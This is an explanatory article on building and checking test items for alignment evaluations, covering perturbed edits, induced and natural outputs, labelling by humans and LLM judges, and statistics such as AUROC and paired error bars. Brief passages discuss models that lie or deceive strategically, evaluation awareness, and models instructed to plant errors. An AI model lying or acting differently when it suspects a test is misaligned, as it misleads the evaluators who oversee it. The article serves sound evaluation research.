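# Synthetic perturbations and naturally sampled outputs as test material for alignment evaluations

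## What are the two kinds of test material?

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend, such as whether it answers truthfully or refuses to help with a crime. Most of these evaluations test language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text in response to a prompt. An evaluation needs test items, each of which is a single prompt, a single output or a pair of outputs for which the tester already knows the correct verdict.

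Test material comes mainly from synthetic perturbation or natural outputs. In synthetic perturbation, the tester takes an existing text, called the seed, and deliberately changes it in a way that has a predictable effect on the verdict. Natural outputs are texts that models produced in ordinary use or from ordinary prompts, which the tester collects and then sorts into good and bad. Much published work falls between the two and uses induced output, which comes from models that someone has told, pressured or trained to show the failure in question. A model writes induced output, as with natural output, but the failure is there because the tester wanted one.

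### Testing a model, testing an evaluator

Some test items examine a model's behaviour. Each is a prompt or the start of a conversation, and the tester compares the model's response with what a good response would contain. Other items examine an evaluator, which is any system that judges outputs. These items already include the output, and the tester checks whether the evaluator's judgement matches the known verdict. Four kinds of evaluator recur in the literature.

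A reward model scores responses numerically, and developers use the scores to train language models or to pick the best of several candidate responses. It learns from pairs of responses in which people or automatic checks have marked one as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". In the standard formulation, which *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses, the difference between two scores determines the probability that the higher-scoring response is better. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

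An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) that receives an output and instructions for assessing it. It may return a score, a preference between two outputs or a ranking, and researchers usually rate it by how well it agrees with human annotators or a stronger model, according to *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

*TRACE* (2026) describes safety classifiers, or guardrail models, that have the narrower task of labeling a user's prompt or a model's response as safe or unsafe under a set of risk categories.

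A lie detector estimates whether a model is lying. Some detectors work from the text, others from the probabilities that the model assigns to words or from its activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition, under which a lie is a false statement that the model believes to be false.

### One question, six answers

A single factual question can show how the two kinds of material differ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots, "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" (Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, is the paper's first author.) The correct answer, given on the dissertation's title page, is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*. The page is dated 16 May 2001 and names Carnegie Mellon University. In the table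 below, the last answer came from a chatbot, and the others are made up for illustration.

| Material | Answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Adam Kalai's dissertation is "Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). | Right |
| Counterfactual edit | Adam Kalai's dissertation is "Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2004). | Wrong |
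| Paraphrase variant | In 2001 Kalai finished a thesis at Carnegie Mellon under the title "Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning". | Right |
| Template | [Person] wrote the dissertation [title] at [university] in [year]. | Depends on what fills the slots |
| Induced output | Adam Kalai's dissertation is "Statistical Methods in On-line Learning" (from a model with instructions to include a subtle error). | Wrong |
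| Natural output | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon (from ChatGPT). | Wrong |

A counterfactual edit is a small change meant to alter one property of the seed and leave the rest alone. In this example, the edit introduces an error by changing the date of a thesis from 2001 to 2004. The tester knows that the new answer is wrong because the original was right and only the year has changed. This reasoning depends on the seed being correct and the edit making it incorrect. Some theses carry one date on the title page and another in the university's degree records, so changing the year by one might leave the answer defensible.

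A paraphrase variant rewords the seed in a way that should not change the verdict, so it is assigned the same verdict as the seed. It tests the evaluator's stability. If an evaluator accepts the seed and rejects the paraphrase, one of the two answers is wrong.

With a template, the verdict comes from the list that fills the slots. A catalogue of a thousand theses yields a thousand true sentences straight away, and the tester can make false ones by swapping years or titles between rows. (A swap between two theses from the same year changes nothing, so even this needs a check.)

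An induced answer is presumably wrong, since the model was told to make an error, but the model may ignore the instruction or try to make an error and say something true, so testers usually check. For the factuality items in their benchmark, Malik and colleagues mix ordinary responses with responses from models told to make subtle errors. Two language models then judge each response's accuracy, and the response gets a label only if they agree.

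Testing a lie detector requires wrong answers that the model itself believes are wrong. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical labelling rule, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Replies to the dissertation question would probably not count as lies under this rule. None of the three chatbots gave the correct title when the researchers simply asked for it, so there is no evidence that any of them knew it.

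Someone has to check whether the natural answer is correct, since the way it was produced doesn't settle that. Checking is easy here because the title page is public. ChatGPT's answer has the right university but the wrong title and year, while DeepSeek and Llama got all three wrong, naming Harvard and MIT respectively. Checking is much harder for a summary of a long report, or for medical advice on which doctors disagree. The title page also can't show whether ChatGPT's answer was deceptive or merely false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that telling strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which are difficult to establish at best. The same sentence can therefore have a certain label when used to test a reward model but an uncertain one when used to test a lie detector.

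Researchers also distinguish on-policy from off-policy text. On-policy text comes from the model under test, and off-policy text comes from any other source, such as another model, a person or an edit. ChatGPT's answer is on-policy in a test of the model behind ChatGPT and off-policy in a test of Llama. The answer with the altered year is off-policy for every model. The distinction is important for lie detectors because a model that is only given a false sentence as input has not asserted anything.

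### What each kind offers

Perturbation gives the tester known verdicts and control over what varies, while sampling gives the real distribution of outputs with less certain verdicts. If an evaluator accepts both the 2001 answer and the 2004 answer, it missed the error in the year, because nothing else differs. If it prefers the correct answer to ChatGPT's, the reason could be the title, the year, or the style.

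Perturbation cannot show which errors occur in real outputs. A tester who edits years has decided that wrong years are worth testing. The three chatbots also invented titles, an error that a tester who had never looked at any real outputs might not have thought to test for.

Sampling also takes a lot of work when failures are rare. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in 2,000 conversations. A tester who wants 100 examples must collect and check about 200,000 conversations, whereas an editor could write 100 in a few days. Induced output is attractive because it supplies failures on demand in a model's own wording. But the tester has chosen the failure, as with an edit, and still has to check the verdict, as with a natural output.

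### Four criteria

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the items in any test as a sample from a much larger set that the tester could have used. Four criteria help to judge how good the sample is. Each has a counterpart in the theory of psychological testing, which *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, applies to AI.

Coverage, which textbooks call content validity, is the share of real failures whose type appears in the test. Suppose 70% of chatbots' errors about dissertations are invented titles, 20% are wrong universities and 10% are wrong years. A test made entirely of altered years would have 10% coverage, however many items it had. Natural outputs have better coverage only if the prompts that produced them are also typical. Kalai and colleagues picked their question to illustrate a point, so the three answers show that chatbots can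 invent thesis titles, but not how often they do.

An artifact is a feature left by the way items were made that lets an evaluator reach the right verdict without using the skill being tested. Suppose the seed had also quoted the dissertation's report number, CMU-CS-01-132, in which "01" stands for the year. The edited answer would then date a report numbered 01 to 2004, and an evaluator that knew nothing about Kalai could mark it wrong from the mismatch alone. Natural outputs can have artifacts too. If every wrong answer comes from a chatbot and every right one from a library catalogue, an evaluator can score perfectly by rejecting chatbot prose. Artifacts are a form of what psychologists call construct-irrelevant variance. Adding items does not remove them, as the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter points out, because systematic errors don't average out the way random ones do.

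Realism is how hard it is to tell a test item from material met in real use. The answer with the altered year is realistic, since a chatbot could easily have written it, but its coverage is poor. A thousand sentences built from one template look like nothing a user would ever see, but if each year appears equally often in true and false sentences, the year alone doesn't indicate whether a sentence is true. Induced output is harder to classify. The wrong title might pass for an ordinary mistake, but the whole conversation would look unusual because it includes an instruction to add a subtle error. In tests of behaviour, low realism also risks evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

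Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts the outcome it stands for, such as the rate of failures after release. It is a property of the score on a whole set of items, not of any one item. An evaluator might catch 95% of altered years and still miss most invented titles in real conversations, so the 95% would be a poor forecast of its usefulness. Realism does not guarantee predictive validity, and even a set of stilted template sentences would forecast well if the evaluators that did best on them also did best in use.

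### Three measures

Pairwise accuracy is the usual score for a reward model. Each item is a prompt with a better and a worse response, and *RMGAP* (2026), a reward-model benchmark, defines pairwise accuracy as the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. Guessing gives 50%. Some benchmarks use a stricter test with one good response and three bad ones, and count a success only when the good one scores highest, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%.

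Lie detectors and safety classifiers often have to judge one output at a time. Many produce a score, and somebody must choose the cut-off above which to raise an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without requiring a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (a lie, for instance) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, a detector might give three lies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.5 and 0.3. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Unlike pairwise accuracy, AUROC compares outputs across different prompts, so it will be lower for a detector whose scores drift with the topic.

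A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when failures are rare. For example, if 10 out of 10,000 answers are lies, a detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers will catch 9 lies and raise 999 false alarms. The same detector looks excellent on a test set that is half lies, because nine out of ten of its flags are correct.

Correlation is the usual way to express predictive validity. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For example, a researcher might score ten reward models on a test, train a language model with each, and check whether the higher-scoring reward models produced better language models. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, compares only the order. Both kinds of correlation can be perfect even when the test is too easy. If every evaluator scores exactly 20 points higher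 on the test than in use, the correlation is 1, but the test scores understate how often each evaluator will fail. With only ten evaluators, one outlier can also change the correlation substantially.

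## How are perturbed test items made and checked?

Testers make perturbed test items by hand-editing seeds, rewording them with software, filling in templates, or asking an LLM to plant an error. All of these methods can produce items with the wrong verdict, so testers have to check the results.

### Edits that flip the verdict

A counterfactual edit is easiest to trust when an expert makes it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, added contrast sets to ten existing test sets. A contrast set is a group of small edits to one seed item, most of which change the correct verdict. For example, one seed is a true statement that two dogs are face to face in a photograph. Changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" makes it false.

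The researchers first listed what each test set was supposed to measure, such as counting or the order of events. They then drew items from the set and edited them with that list in mind. They avoided looking at any model's answers while editing, because edits tuned against one model measure that model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 took roughly 17 to 50 hours.

Keeping the edits small helps reveal when a model relies on accidental cues. Test sets often contain such cues, such as a word that appears mostly in false statements. A small edit usually leaves the cue in place while reversing the correct answer, so a model that relies on the cue gives both versions the same answer and gets one wrong.

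All ten models did worse on the edits than on the original tests. The table shows five of the results. The models were at or near the best of their time but are now long out of date. Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model got the seed and every edit right.

| Test set | Original test | Edits | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM (is an argument for or against a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
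| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 (statements about pairs of photographs) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The edits might be harder than the seeds, or some might be faulty. To check, the researchers took four of the tests themselves, and nobody answered items they had written. On film reviews, they scored 94.3% on the seeds and 93.9% on the edits, so faulty edits do not explain the model's ten-point drop. On Quoref, which asks who or what a phrase refers to, the researchers' score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so harder or faulty items could account for some of the model's drop.

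A bad score on a contrast set is more informative than a good one, because it exposes a gap. Gardner and colleagues point out that nobody can write every possible edit of a seed, so a model with a good score may still have gaps.

### Rewordings that keep the verdict

Software is better at rewording a seed than at flipping its verdict, because flipping it usually requires a model that can already do the task. The simplest way to reword a seed is to substitute words. TextFooler, a well-known program, finds the words that most affect a model's answer and replaces them with words that have similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning).

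Words with similar embeddings are not always synonyms. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading programs that search for word substitutions to make a model change its answer. The substitutions often altered the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened the limits on substitutions to match human judgments of meaning and grammar, the programs' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Much of the models' apparent fragility had come from bad substitutions. Using a synonym database doesn't solve the problem either. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) notes that programs using WordNet, one such database, ignore which sense a word has in the sentence.

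Back-translation translates a text into another language and then back into the original, which can change the sentence structure as well as the words. This is risky for anything that must stay word for word. For example, if an answer gives the title of Kalai's dissertation, back-translation could reword the title and make the answer wrong.

LLMs now do much of this work. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used GPT-4.1-mini to reword questions and then applied three filters:

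- A word count removed rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, measured against the shorter text.
- GPT-4.1-mini checked that both versions asked for exactly the same information.
- A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, checked that each version implied the other.

People then reviewed about 1,250 pairs, with 92–98% agreement across the datasets. This review is important because GPT-4.1-mini had been checking its own output.

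LLMs also sometimes refuse to reword particular kinds of test items. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the model refused to reword 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions, typically because they contained explicit language or triggered its safety mechanisms. That loss is trivial for a general benchmark, but it could be much larger for a safety test, where many prompts are harmful requests.

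### Templates

Templates produce many test items from a few word lists. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models with templates. One template is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", which yields sentences such as "I didn't love the food". The software makes every combination of the list entries, so five negations, ten verbs and twenty things give 1,000 negative sentences. A language model can suggest words for a slot, but a person has to sort them. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions included both "loved" and "regret".

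CheckList has three types of test, which the researchers tried on systems that rate a text as positive, negative or neutral:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known verdicts. "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not count as negative. Commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of the items of this form.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer. Replacing one place name with another in tweets to airlines changed the answer of Google's system 20.8% of the time.
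- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer one way, or at least not the other. When the researchers added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets, Google's system rated 34.6% of them as noticeably more positive.

These failure rates describe systems from 2019, but the test types are still useful. Invariance and directional tests need only a correct expectation about how a change should affect the output, so testers can use them without a correct verdict for the seed. They suit reward models because a reward score has no correct value on its own. For example, a tester can expect that adding a false date to an answer should not raise its score, without deciding what score the answer deserves.

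Templates also helped people find faults. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. But templated text can be unrealistic. One template produced "Do I think that is an awkward customer service? Yes". A mistake in a template or word list also spreads to every item that uses it.

### Errors planted by an LLM

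Many recent tests use an LLM to insert errors into correct answers. The prompt in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) supplies a question, a worked solution, a type of mistake and a step number. The LLM must put one such mistake in that step, continue to a different final answer, and describe what it did. The tester then knows which step contains the error.

Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, planted errors in mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. One of their examples proves that if a < b and b < c, then a < c. The proof gives the two assumptions the names h1 and h2 and combines them with a standard rule:

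- Correct: `lt_trans h1 h2`
- Incorrect: `lt_trans h2 h1`

The rule applies only when the first inequality ends with the term that begins the second. The correct version puts a < b before b < c, so the shared term is b. After the swap, b < c comes first and ends with c, but a < b begins with a, so Lean rejects the proof.

The benchmark has 250 pairs of proofs, one correct and one incorrect, with 50 pairs for each of five strategies. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the incorrect versions. The table shows how often two judges chose the correct proof. A judge scored on a pair only by choosing the correct proof in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

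| Strategy | Starting material | What the LLM does | Claude Opus 4.5 | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal change | Correct proof | Alters one name, symbol or step | 46% | 28% |
| Misleading comments | Failed proof from a theorem-proving model | Adds comments that defend it | 52% | 34% |
| Python code | Theorem | Writes Python instead of a Lean proof | 72% | 100% |
| Forced mistake | Theorem | Writes a proof with a typical error | 50% | 12% |
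| Verbose proof | Theorem | Writes a long, elaborate proof | 60% | 2% |

Only the minimal changes are strictly counterfactual edits. The forced mistakes are induced output, because the LLM wrote a whole proof after being told to get it wrong. The verbose proofs are closer to natural output, because the published prompt contains instructions to write a long, complex proof but no instruction to include an error, and the proofs that fail are identified with Lean.

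The overall score depends heavily on the mix of strategies. For example, 20 of CompassJudger's 35.2 points come from noticing Python, which requires no understanding of proofs. Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, had the highest overall score, 59.8%. It also wrote the errors, and the study can't show whether that helped.

Testing both orders was also essential. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that specialises in writing proofs, chose correctly 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second. The average of about 52% would hide that the model nearly always picked the first proof.

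### Checking that the verdict is right

Lean can determine whether a proof is valid, but few subjects have such a checker. For ordinary text, testers often report a flip rate. This can mean the share of edits that change the correct verdict, which should be close to 100% for counterfactual edits. It can also mean the share of items on which a model changes its answer, which should be close to zero for paraphrases. *iFlip* (2026) uses a model's answers to assess counterfactual edits. This makes sense for explaining the model, but it can't validate a test item, because the model may be wrong.

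*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared model and human judgments of whether edits to short texts had changed their labels as intended. The edits were meant as extra training data, but the same question arises in testing. Five LLMs made the edits, and 90 people labelled samples of the results. For film reviews, only 42% to 73% of the edits had flipped the verdict, depending on the LLM and the editing method, so a tester who trusted the edits would have mislabelled 27% to 58% of the items. Checking the edits with another model was not enough, since even the best judge's flip rate differed from the human rate by an average of 22.78 percentage points. The editing models were small by current standards, so newer ones may do better.

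Rewordings have the opposite problem, since they may change the verdict when they should not. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the AdvGLUE benchmark by applying 14 attack methods to standard language tests. In one example, a program replaced "influenced" with "infected" in a question about people who had influenced your life. They report that around 90% of the automatically generated examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators.

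The detailed figures show that people rejected between 53% and 71% of the items they judged across the five tasks, so 90% overstates how many were invalid or ambiguous, though most were. Of every 100 word-level attacks that had fooled a model on film reviews, about 62 were dropped because they did not fool two other models, and 16 because they changed too many words. Neither failure proves that an item is invalid. Five people then judged each of the remaining 22, and an item was kept only if at least four agreed on a verdict that matched the seed's. About 12 failed this test and 10 passed.

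The filtering also affects what the scores mean. Three models had already got every word-level item in AdvGLUE wrong before other models were tested on it. The low scores on AdvGLUE (one model's score fell from 93.2 on the ordinary benchmark to 41.7) therefore measure performance on selected hard cases, not on typical rewordings.

Current projects usually combine automatic filters with human review. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) plants errors in medical answers, and an LLM judge checks that each error is of the intended type, could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fits the surrounding text. The paper also uses programmatic checks and a review by clinicians. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) uses GPT-4o to check errors planted in financial documents. For calculations, GPT-4o has to write out the formula instead of just giving a verdict. Five experts then remove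 any planted errors that may have introduced a second, unintended error.

A human audit also measures how much error remains. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators judged 88% of edits correct, so a perfect evaluator would disagree with the answer key on about 12% of the items. Differences between evaluators that score near 88% therefore mean little.

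Even a correct edit can change more than the tester intended, so some studies include harmless edits as controls. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) started with 193 verified records of tasks done correctly in a simulated hospital system, 137 from AI agents' runs and 56 scripted. A program made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a tenfold overdose or a missing laboratory check. If the agent's final answer mentioned the dose, the program changed it there too, so that a mismatch would not reveal the error. Another 60 copies had harmless changes, such as a different order of fields. If a judge flags the harmless copies as often as the faulty ones, it is reacting to the editing. When an LLM plants the errors, a fair control would be an LLM rewrite with no error, because rewriting may change the style.

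The evaluator also has to be able to see the change. Many of the errors Ghafouri inserted left the agent's final answer unchanged. Judges who saw only that answer flagged 56% of the correct records and about the same share of these faulty ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Someone who looked only at the faulty records might wrongly conclude that the judges had caught about half the errors.

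### Scoring seeds and edits together

Because each edit has a seed, testers can compare results pair by pair. Suppose an LLM judge assesses 100 correct answers and an edited, incorrect version of each. It gets 90 of the seeds right and 80 of the edits, and in 79 cases it gets both right. The other numbers follow:

| | Edit judged correctly | Edit judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Seed judged correctly** | 79 | 11 |
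| **Seed judged wrongly** | 1 | 9 |

Contrast consistency, the share of sets in which every version is judged correctly, is 79%. It is a stricter measure than average accuracy, which is 85%. A judge that approves everything would average 50% but have a consistency of zero. But consistency depends on the size of each set. Random guessing gets both versions in a pair right 25% of the time, and a seed and four edits all right only about 3% of the time.

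The judge does 10 points worse on the edits, and the standard error estimates how much that difference would vary with a different sample of seeds. The judge does equally well on both versions in 88 of the 100 pairs, so the whole difference comes from the other 12, which split 11 to 1. The paired standard error is √((0.12 − 0.10²)/100) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points. Treating the two sets as independent would give √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. Accounting for the pairing therefore narrows the 95% confidence interval from about 0–20 points to about 3.5–16.5.

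Pairing reduces the standard error because the judge's successes on the seeds and on the edits overlap more than chance would predict. With success rates of 90% and 80%, chance predicts that it would get both versions right in 72 cases, and the paired standard error would then be 5 points, the same as without pairing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired analysis wherever it is practical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) compares edited and unedited solutions with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the pairs in which the two results differ. If those pairs were equally likely to favor either version, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur about 0.6% of the time.

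Pairing also shows changes that cancel out in the averages. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered 52.3% of one set of questions correctly in their original wording and 52.7% by majority vote across different wordings. But the majority result differed from the original result for 16% of the questions.

When each seed has several rewordings, a few bad ones can distort a strict measure. If 5% of rewordings change the meaning, a set of ten has about a 40% chance of containing at least one that does. Some of the disagreement within such a set would then come from the tester's error. Majority votes are less sensitive to bad rewordings.

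A model that doesn't know the answer to a question will probably fail every paraphrase of it, so ten paraphrases are not ten independent pieces of evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, instead of individual paraphrases. In a test with 100 seed questions and 1,000 paraphrases, the error bars depend mainly on the 100 seed questions.

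## How are real outputs collected and labelled?

A natural output has no label when it is sampled, unlike a perturbed item, which takes its label from its seed. To build a test set from natural outputs, the tester chooses prompts and a pool of models to answer them, samples outputs, labels each one, and filters the results.

### Prompts from real users

Many researchers take their prompts from *WildChat*, a public collection of 1,039,785 conversations with OpenAI models from 204,736 IP addresses. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected them by offering free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, from April 2023 to May 2024. About three-quarters of the conversations used GPT-3.5-Turbo and the rest used GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data agreement and separately confirm that the researchers could publish their data. Software removed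 names, phone numbers and other personal details. The researchers held back another 14,743 conversations for a benchmark called WildBench.

About 53% of the turns are in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. In a sample of English conversations, users asked for general assistance or creative writing in 62% of the opening prompts and for code in 7%.

The users were not typical of the public. Zhao and colleagues think that most had links to the IT world, because Hugging Face hosted the chatbots, and that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted toxic content. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10.5% of user turns as toxic. A few people also supplied a lot of the material. One jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training, appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. A random sample of harmful prompts will contain many copies of it, but removing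 duplicates also removes the information about how often people used it.

WildChat has few long conversations and very little agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations to forecast failure rates at OpenAI. About 67% of these had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A later release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in traffic towards the end and uses only the conversations before September 2024.

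A tester can keep the replies in WildChat or generate new ones with a current model. Sheahan and Carroll replaced only the final reply in each conversation. That reply is on-policy for the new model, but any earlier replies still come from the old model.

### How many outputs, and from how many models?

Finding rare failures requires large samples. If each sample fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small, because ln(0.05) is about −3. For a failure that occurs once in 2,000 conversations, a tester needs about 6,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a rate of 3 in 100,000, the number is about 100,000. Conversely, a tester who finds no failures in n samples can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

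A test set needs many failures, though, and at a rate of 3 in 100,000, collecting 100 would take about 3.3 million samples on average. As with rare lies, a labeller's false alarms can far outnumber the real failures. The tester can recheck the flagged outputs, but rechecking all the others is impractical, so any failure the labeller missed will probably remain undetected.

The 3/p rule assumes that samples are independent, but outputs from the same model tend to resemble each other. A model that invents one citation will probably invent more. With N outputs in total and m from each model, the number of independent outputs that would carry the same information is roughly:

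N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the within-model correlation. It is 0 if two outputs from one model are no more alike than outputs from different models, and 1 if all of a model's outputs get the same verdict. With 2,000 outputs from 20 models, m is 100. If ρ is 0.05, the effective sample size is 2,000/(1 + 99 × 0.05) = 2,000/5.95, or about 336. The correct error bars are √5.95 ≈ 2.4 times as wide as they would be if all 2,000 outputs were independent.

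Taking more outputs from the same models barely helps. Ten times as many from the same 20 models would be worth about 393 independent outputs, and the total could never exceed 400 however many were taken. But 2,000 outputs from 200 models, ten from each, would be worth about 1,379.

Testers need this correction only if they want to draw conclusions about models beyond the 20 in the pool, but related prompts cause the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example from DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error three times as large.

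### Who decides the verdict?

A program can label outputs when the task has a checkable answer, such as a number, or code that must pass a test. Labelling this way is inexpensive and consistent, but the program may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The official program accepts only "Acadia National Park", so it fails an agent that names the right park in a full sentence.

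People can handle unexpected wording, but they don't always agree. A majority vote produces a label even when the question has no clear answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used items with labels from 100 people each, including pairs of sentences that people labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. On some pairs, people split almost evenly between the three answers, so another 100 people might well have produced a different label.

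Testers increasingly use several LLM judges and trust the verdicts the judges agree on. If the judges' errors were independent, agreement would be strong evidence that a verdict is correct. Three judges that each chose the worse of two responses 8% of the time would all do so on only about one item in 2,000 (0.08³ ≈ 0.0005).

In practice, judges share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each was 91–93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The clustering formula also applies to votes, so n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For these three, that is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4. A panel of ten smaller judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

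Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. The correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

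Agreement can also rise because labellers work from the same report. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label WildChat conversations as failures or not. The two models agreed 86% of the time when they worked from the transcripts, and 94% when they instead received the same short report of signals in the conversation, such as user frustration. These two models and a third had tagged the signals earlier. The labels may have improved, but two labellers with the same report would tend to agree more anyway, and any mistake in the report would affect both.

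Experts are usually the best available labellers for difficult material, but they are slow and expensive. They also make mistakes, so a careful tester has a second expert label some of the items.

### A complete case: AgentRewardBench

Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench to test how well LLM judges assess web agents, which are models that carry out tasks in a browser. Each item is a trajectory, the record of what the agent saw, wrote and did. The researchers ran agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3 on 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks. Llama cannot process images, so it was not given the 100 visual tasks, and it timed out on two others. This left 1,302 trajectories. The failures are natural outputs because the agents were not told to fail, although the tasks came from benchmarks rather than users.

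Six experts on web agents labelled the trajectories. For each one, an expert recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. A second expert labelled GPT-4o's trajectories on one of the five benchmarks, and the two experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time. The experts discussed disagreements until they settled on a label. If two experts are equally accurate and make independent errors, 89.3% agreement means each is wrong about 6% of the time. Most trajectories had only one labeller, so a few percent of the labels are probably wrong.

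The researchers then compared the experts' labels with those of 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own programs. Precision is the share of an evaluator's claimed successes that the experts also labelled as successes, and recall is the share of the successes labelled by the experts that the evaluator found. No judge had a precision above 70%. The best, a GPT-4o judge, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The programs had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall, so they missed almost half of the successes. The table shows how this affected the agents' overall success rates.

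| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (no visual tasks) | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The programs ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts rated GPT-4o nine points higher. The judge ranked the agents correctly but overrated Qwen by 9.4 points and Llama by only 0.5, so subtracting a constant from its scores would not correct them.

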